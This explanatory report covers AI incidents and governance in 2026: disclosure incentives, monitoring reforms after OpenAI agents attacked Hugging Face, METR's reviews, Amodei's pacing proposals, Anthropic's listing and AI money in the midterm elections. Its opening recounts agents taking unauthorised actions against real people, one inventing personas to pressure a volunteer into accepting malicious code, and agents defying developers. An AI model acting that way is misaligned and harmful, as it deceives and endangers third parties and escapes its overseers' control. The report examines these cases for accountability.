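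The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert on 28 July and published its findings a week later.

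These disclosures probably cover only part of the problem. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions.

### How one admission affects the next

A company that discovers an incident nobody else knows about has to weigh the cost of admitting it against the risk of being found out. Suppose an admission would cost it 20 in lost business and exposure after a cover-up would cost 100. If the chance of exposure is 10%, silence has an expected cost of 10, so it is cheaper than admission. Once a rival has admitted something similar, journalists, customers and staff know what to look for. If this raises the chance of exposure to 30%, the expected cost of silence rises to 30, which is more than the cost of admission. An admission may also cost less than before, because the rival's disclosure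 has already caused most of the shock and the company can present its own case as milder, as Anthropic did.

One company's admission can also make the next company's harder. After OpenAI published its technical report, members of Congress pressed Anthropic to publish one of comparable depth and complained that it had withheld information they had requested. A company whose incident is worse than its rival's will look bad by comparison. And if officials and customers punish the first company to disclose an incident much more than those that say nothing, others will learn to stay silent.

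| Response to a failure | Legal duty | Chance of exposure | Customers and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and full disclosure | Satisfies most reporting duties, but gives plaintiffs evidence | Little left to expose, apart from mistakes in the first account | Immediate alarm; victims can protect themselves, and officials have more reason to believe later statements |
| Minimal disclosure | May satisfy a narrow duty, but a misleading statement can itself be unlawful | Substantial, since victims, staff and investigators can fill the gaps | Less alarm at first; each correction costs credibility |
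| Silence | Lawful only if the company has no duty to report or to warn victims | High if a victim has records, low if only the company does | No immediate loss; much greater distrust if the truth comes out, while victims stay at risk |

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly in July but with few details, then gave a much fuller account 36 days later. The law may have had little to do with these disclosures, because under California's SB 53 a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, though other categories might have applied. Where the legal duty is doubtful, a company's decision to disclose depends mostly on who else holds the evidence. Full disclosure is safer when a victim has records of the attack, but silence is tempting when only the company has them. Outsiders then depend on the company to come forward voluntarily or on an employee willing to report the incident.

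### Aviation's protection for people who report

American aviation rules are designed to reduce the penalties for admitting mistakes. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. An airline can usually avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA discovers it and then fixes the cause. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can legally compel evidence, but courts may not use its conclusions about the cause in suits for damages.

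Similar protection would make AI companies less afraid that a frank report will help someone sue them. But the FAA can safely be lenient because it can also inspect airlines and ground their aircraft. If a government offered AI developers immunity without having such powers over them, it might receive many reports of trivial faults and none of serious ones.

Immunity also wouldn't have solved OpenAI's main problem in June, which was that nobody with authority understood how serious the alert was, even though staff investigated it. METR's proposal, described by The Decoder, addresses this better. Companies would systematically log cases in which agents misbehave and submit the most serious to independent investigation. Logging the late-May sighting and the June alert together might have made the pattern obvious before July.

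### Changes at OpenAI

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most agents its staff used for programming, but it did not monitor the tests in which the attack began. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the system.

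In August OpenAI began to require such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. By late August the attack had become a "canonical event" for the industry, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and it strengthened calls for pacing.

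In October, METR published an outside review that found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had used in July. OpenAI announced the same month that it now monitors every test and every trial-and-error training run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These measures take computing power and research time, so they are more than symbolic. But outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI is keeping them up unless it gives a reviewer access again.

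### The dispute over METR's independence

Critics objected that a company under investigation shouldn't choose the investigators, the dates and the questions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR depends on companies' goodwill to be invited back, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Few people outside the companies have the skills for this work, and many of those who do have worked for or alongside a developer.

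METR responds that it took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. It also kept the right to state on the front page whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported no important removals beyond those noted in the text. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some judgements during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

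The policy on payment doesn't address the larger problem, which is that an evaluator can go easy on a company to keep its access, as METR's footnote implies. METR's report doesn't look lenient about the agents' behaviour, since it made the attack seem larger and more deceptive than OpenAI had first suggested. The limits on the report's scope are a stronger reason for distrust, because they kept METR from examining OpenAI's own decisions, which a customer or regulator would most want an outsider to judge.

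METR obtained better terms for its investigation of Anthropic's first three incidents. Anthropic agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and to let employees share confidential information. But the investigation still required Anthropic's consent, which a company with more to hide could refuse to give. Under Anthropic's June framework, large developers could no longer refuse an outside evaluator.

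## The September 2026 call to slow down and the planned share listings

In September 2026, Dario Amodei voluntarily promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's work, giving up the company's option to refuse them. He also called on the whole industry to slow down. Ten weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest share listing in history, and some critics think the call to slow down was part of the sales pitch.

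By 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier developers had already signed a public statement on pacing, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. Coxon called for a pause so that "superhuman" systems would not escape their makers' control, according to an Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026).

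| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay; the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google back it that weekend |
| 14 September | Stock markets fall; President Trump calls fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" |
| 23 September | Sam Altman addresses the UN Security Council |
| 29 September | AI companies and Trump sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
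| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its listing documents |
| 5 November | METR reports that progress at Anthropic has sped up sharply |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 24 November | Axios reports on staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe to release |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes a sequel |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines under the Accord |

Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, called the agreement of four leading rivals a huge leap forward for regulation. He described them as endorsing a potential pause, which is more than Amodei had proposed and closer to what Coxon wanted. But endorsing an essay commits a company to very little, and Amodei's one firm promise bound only Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reported that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the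 plan. Nvidia would lose sales if its customers trained fewer models.

Share prices fell on the Monday, which suggests that investors thought a slowdown was possible. AI was one of the few reliable sources of economic growth that year. The Associated Press reported that Trump made his "hoax" remark that Monday, and Olson wrote on the Tuesday that hopes of quick action were already gone.

Altman made the argument to the Security Council, and PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) shows him speaking there. The Associated Press reported that he and Amodei wanted governments to regulate the most advanced models and have independent testers examine them before release. Altman had asked the US Senate for similar measures in 2023, before OpenAI shifted to supporting milder federal bills.

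Trump signed the Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the promises easier to check than most that companies made to the White House in 2023. But a company can meet the December deadline by hiring a lenient auditor, and the standards that might rule this out are not due until a month later.

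### The three steps

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

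He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little about how to control stronger ones. He now thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

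| Step | What it involves | Did it bind Anthropic at once? | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with access like an employee's check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models | Yes | Governments, if rivals are to do the same |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress | No | Rivals, and governments that permit the agreement |
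| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China | No | The United States, its allies and China |

The second step needs governments partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The third would have to include ways to check that each country complied. Amodei didn't insist on this order, so Anthropic could take the first step while the other two made no progress.

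The first step would still be useful by itself, because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without knowing what happens inside the company, but it wouldn't slow anything. Anthropic has argued that if one company paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is" and do little else (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic gave much the same reason in February for withdrawing its unconditional promise to pause.

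### The race to the top

Amodei justifies building a technology he considers dangerous by appealing to what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is workable, then relies on recruits, customers and journalists to push its rivals into copying it. He said the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest.

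This is his own account, and recruits have a reason to praise whatever their new employer is proud of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that rivals may get a false impression of what job candidates care about. Safety frameworks did spread after Anthropic adopted its policy in 2023, but the governments at the Seoul summit had asked for them too. Exceptions for competition have since become common, so companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments.

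The payoffs in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race suggest that a race to the top is hard to start but fairly easy to keep going. A firm facing a reckless rival earned 1 by taking precautions and 31 by skipping them, so customers, recruits and officials would have to add a reward of more than 30 to make precautions worthwhile. If the rival was also careful, the firm earned 51 with precautions and 61 without, so a reward of just over 10 would be enough.

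Amodei concedes a "real tension" in the idea, because the leading company can do the most to make its rivals more careful but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. He says a company that isn't in front can still influence its rivals this way, but less strongly. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to seek the lead at all. He argues that the company encourages its rivals both to take more care and to build superintelligence faster, and that the extra care isn't worth the extra speed if even the most careful company's precautions are far from adequate.

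### The November sequel

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them and lists the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. The table pairs each principle with the closest voluntary step.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes periodic risk reports |
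| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| Embedded evaluators | The same access at every company covered, as in bank supervision | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help to improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
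| Pacing | No training or deployment of more capable models without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 were following. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise.

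The proposed law goes well beyond the framework that Anthropic published in June, which dealt mainly with model releases. It would let an outside body stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Amodei also wants states to still be able to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it carelessly caused.

The speed limit is the easiest part to measure. When Anthropic finishes a model that pushes the frontier forward, its staff wait 14 days before using it in work on the capabilities of later models, though they may use it for safety work during that time. According to Parekh, Reuters noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how short the voluntary wait was. He had earlier compared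 AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argued that the driver must stop instead of slowing down.

Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a critical level of capability. On that assumption, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said would make a great difference. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because staff could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

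The delay to pretraining probably hurts Anthropic more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the delay. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

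Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence of why investors were buying, but they don't seem to have considered the delay a serious loss. In September, however, markets had fallen at the prospect of every company slowing down.

### Where the listings stand

Three frontier developers moved towards the stock market in June 2026. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidential drafts for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed that month and raised $75 billion.

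Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and were near $95 by the afternoon. They briefly fell below $83 the following week, then reached $98.85 on the morning of Amodei's sequel.

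OpenAI has not listed. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI was already considering the delay in June because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). The delay therefore isn't evidence of caution about AI.

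### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it listed (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also listed its dispute with the Pentagon and damage to Amodei's reputation as risks.

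Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, nevertheless thinks Anthropic played the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he writes that the company mentioned extinction only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical matter, and tried to sound like a normal company. The warning is extreme by the standards of other listings but mild compared with Amodei's essays. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that the company wrote at length about losses to shareholders and very little about harm to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus for the public.

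| Subject | What Anthropic or Amodei told the public | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | "We must slow the pace" of improvement | It will admit embedded evaluators, but other pacing has to cover the whole industry |
| AI that improves AI | Companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | "Closing the loop" is central to the business, which will lose to rivals without it |
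| Profit and safety | The company has often given up revenue for its mission | It must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose |

The first two entries in the right-hand column follow Mowshowitz's reading. The messages on slowing down are consistent, because Amodei had also told the public that his second and third steps depended on others. But a reader who remembered only the headline could easily have expected Anthropic to do more on its own.

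The messages on self-improvement are harder to reconcile. "Closing the loop" means getting AI to build better AI. Amodei's speed limit would prevent only the full version, in which no human takes part, so Anthropic could support it and still automate most of its research. But the public heard mainly about the danger of this process, while investors heard that the company's success depended on it.

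Anthropic also had $895.4 billion of commitments to pay for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic needs to grow very fast to meet them, and a long industry-wide slowdown could make that much harder.

Anthropic's shareholders will have little direct power to push for speed. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh profit against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

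This reduces the risk that new owners will change the company's goals, one of the doubts Patell and Guest raise about any promise. But it protects the public less than it may seem to, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance, and Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the founders decide to race, people outside the company have no vote to stop them.

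### When a safety claim misleads investors

Investors have much stronger legal remedies than the public if a company misinforms them about AI risk. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the registration statement was accurate. Wilfully including a false statement can be a crime.

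Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious safety problem, and its shares fell from $83 to $60 when the problem came out. A buyer could claim up to $23 a share. The offering covered 980 million shares, so if every original buyer still held them, the total could reach about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that something else had caused part of the fall. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is far smaller, at $1 million.

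The law also explains some of those 69,800 words. A company is more likely to be sued for omitting a danger than for mentioning one unnecessarily, so its lawyers include every danger they can think of. Anthropic's warning about extinction is therefore weak evidence of what its leaders believe. A company can still mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. For example, a statement that models "may" behave dangerously in tests would be a problem if the company knew they already had.

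Essays, interviews and posts are covered by the general ban on securities fraud. To win a suit under it, investors must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about the truth, and that they lost money as a result. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a false claim about a six-week delay could lead to such a suit. Courts usually dismiss suits over vague assurances, such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A listed company therefore has a stronger reason to be accurate when it makes specific promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them.

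### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR tested some of Anthropic's claims two weeks before the listing. Anthropic gave it internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

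In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and he linked to a redacted copy of the report as an example of how the company informed the public. Anthropic may have made an honest mistake, since progress is hard to measure while it is happening. Still, the essay contained a stronger warning than the formal report, whose purpose was to assess the danger.

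METR also complained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic argued that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, since rivals might learn what to copy from an account of how AI accelerates research. But outsiders have to trust METR's estimate without seeing much of the basis for it, and they can't judge whether each redaction protected the public or the company. A government body with access to the full text could check this without giving the details to competitors.

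Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which the company meets if it either observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. METR had gone further by crediting AI with most of a speed-up that had already happened.

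Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether METR's report prompted this statement, but the two came close together at a time when an omission could have been very expensive. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, and trading began two days later.

The threshold appears to activate the conditional promises in Anthropic's policy on delaying highly capable models. Even then, those promises may require very little, because they don't apply when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival.

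### Staff who doubt that the models are safe to release

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

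OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The July attack supports the second point, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Six days after the Axios report, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models.

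"Many employees" is an imprecise measure, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their doubts are still better evidence of danger than an executive's speech, because staff see the tests, and those who own shares could lose money if customers or regulators are alarmed. Coxon gave up more by leaving a job. A wish to promote the company is a poor explanation for employees who want training to stop, even if stories about uncontrollable models also make the companies seem more advanced.

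### The critics and the replies to them

David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead in place. That depends on the rule. A law that stopped all companies at today's level of capability would keep the leaders in front. Amodei's speed limit would instead apply only to models that advance the frontier, which would help the companies behind, since they could keep working while the leader waited. His requirements for testing and security are closer to what Sacks fears, because newcomers would also have to pay for them once they neared the frontier. A slowdown could also lead to restrictions on the cheap Chinese models that many American businesses use, as Olson points out, and this would bring the leading companies more customers.

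In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's authority more than to his motives. He believes Amodei means what he writes but says Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that supervisors are inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without such backing would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. The evaluators would also be tempted to seek jobs at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level posts advertised at around $400,000 a year.

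Amodei now wants a law under which government or licensed testers could block a model, which is far from self-regulation and answers part of this criticism. METR also criticised Anthropic in its November reviews, just before a record share sale, which suggests that an evaluator dependent on the company's goodwill won't always protect it. The redactions do support Karpf, because METR could object to them but couldn't overrule them. Anthropic can also end a voluntary arrangement with its evaluators, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

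Summarizing his argument in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the listing. Mowshowitz's figures strengthen the point, since Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand. A delay would have been an expensive and visible sign of restraint, but it would not necessarily have slowed research for some time, because the company had so much money.

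Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that exist today. Her main example was military AI, which is already used to kill people. None of Amodei's five principles deals directly with weapons, surveillance or the environmental effects of data centres. Her criticism fits Anthropic less well than some of its rivals, because Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over limits on weapons and surveillance. Amodei also gave an attack that had already happened as one of his two reasons for slowing down. But a legislator with time for only one AI bill would still have to choose between existential risk and present dangers.

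Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thinks the calls for caution were meant to win over investors. In his view, a company that seems the safest bet attracts money and computing deals that smaller competitors can't get. He called this advantage a "moat" with safety as the excuse. The share sale doesn't show whether he is right. Investors paid more than expected on the day, but the $1.5 trillion valuation was below the $2 trillion target Olson reported in September. A general slowdown would also threaten the growth those investors were paying for.

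Gavin Baker, a technology investor, accepted that Amodei was surely sincere and added that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Both can be true, so the fact that a proposal benefits the company doesn't show that its leaders are pretending. More useful evidence would come from cases where safety conflicts with the company's advantage.

| Situation | If safety comes first | If advantage comes first | Evidence by early December |
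|---|---|---|---|
| A rival overtakes Anthropic during the delay | It keeps to the delay or extends it | It starts training early | None yet; pretraining is due in January at the earliest |
| An evaluator has bad news | It lets the evaluator publish the reasons | It hides them or ends the access | METR published its criticism, but without most of the key evidence |
| Congress considers a strict law | It supports terms as strict as those in the essay | It works to soften them | Mixed; safety advocates called a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October too weak |
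| Slowing down hurts the share price | It continues | It shortens the waits | None yet; the shares rose when Amodei announced the delay |

The embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence by confirming when pretraining begins, whether the computers and data were ready in November, and what Anthropic did with the extra six weeks. This would help outsiders only if Anthropic let the evaluators publish their findings.

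## Lobbying Congress and spending in the 2026 elections

Most of what Amodei proposed in November needs an act of Congress. By then, AI companies, their executives and their investors had spent more than a year trying to influence who was elected to Congress and which bills it considered. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that they gave over $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups ahead of the midterm elections. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission, but a politically active nonprofit can usually keep its donors secret.

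### The campaign groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry group, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a federal override of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to filings (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). By April 2026 the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The network supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, supports only Republicans.

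Public First started some months later to counter Leading the Future, and it campaigns for stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertisements, but the donation can still help the network's election spending indirectly, because having $40 million for other work lets the network save more of its other donors' money for elections. Public First also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog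 Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, get their money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They want to make taking the AI industry's money a political liability for candidates.

Meta runs its own groups, which concentrate on state elections. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company had committed $65 million to four of them, including the American Technology Excellence Project. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that more than $20 million had gone into state races by August, most of it from Meta and Google. State legislatures matter to these companies because California and New York passed laws on frontier AI while Congress passed none.

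Gage's count of federal filings shows that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million for or against congressional candidates by 6 November. Groups on the industry's side, including the better-known network, Leading the Future, spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Anthropic's chief executive and researchers were among the donors on the pro-regulation side, so the spending did not simply pit the AI industry against its critics.

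### One primary in New York

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and $21.3 million of it (42%) was for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th District. Leading the Future appeared to see him as an example of a kind of Democratic messaging that it wanted to stop before it spread, according to *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. One group that advertised for Bores had only one donor up to the end of 2025, who worked at Anthropic.

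Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The race was the most expensive contest Public First entered. Bores finished second in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future then became much more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A week before polling day, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

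### What the advertisements talked about

Many of the advertisements didn't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. The same donors paid to promote a Democrat in Utah and a Republican in Texas. Think Big told Utah voters that they could trust the Democrat, Ben McAdams, because he had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. An advertisement for the Republican, Chris Gober, whom American Mission supported, called him a "MAGA warrior".

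Public First's super PACs were no more open about AI in their names. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that both sides' groups had generic names and ran advertisements that did not mention AI. One exception was an advertisement in Kansas by Alliance for a Better Future. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the advertisement promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Senator Roger Marshall, the Republican the group was supporting, lost.

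A group that wants to elect a friendly legislator has good reason to run ads about whatever issues win votes. But a candidate who wins on issues other than AI has no mandate from voters on AI, and voters can't easily tell that an AI company's president helped pay for the ads.

### The results

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The table shows some races in which AI groups spent money, with sums from White, Stan and Gage. Press reports give a higher figure for South Carolina than the filings do.

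| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout won the primary and lost the general election |
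| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, a Republican | Collins lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in the primary | Marques won the primary and lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in the primary | Ricketts won both |

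Hashim (2026), who writes for Transformer, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups had failed while safety groups "won big", but cautioned that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. That weakens the conclusion, because a group can hardly take credit for a win that its issue didn't cause.

Party explains the results better than spending by Leading the Future or Public First. Gage names thirteen candidates whom the two networks supported, not counting Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First supported one of the winning Democrats, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. In Florida's 25th District, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat a Republican supported by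 Public First.

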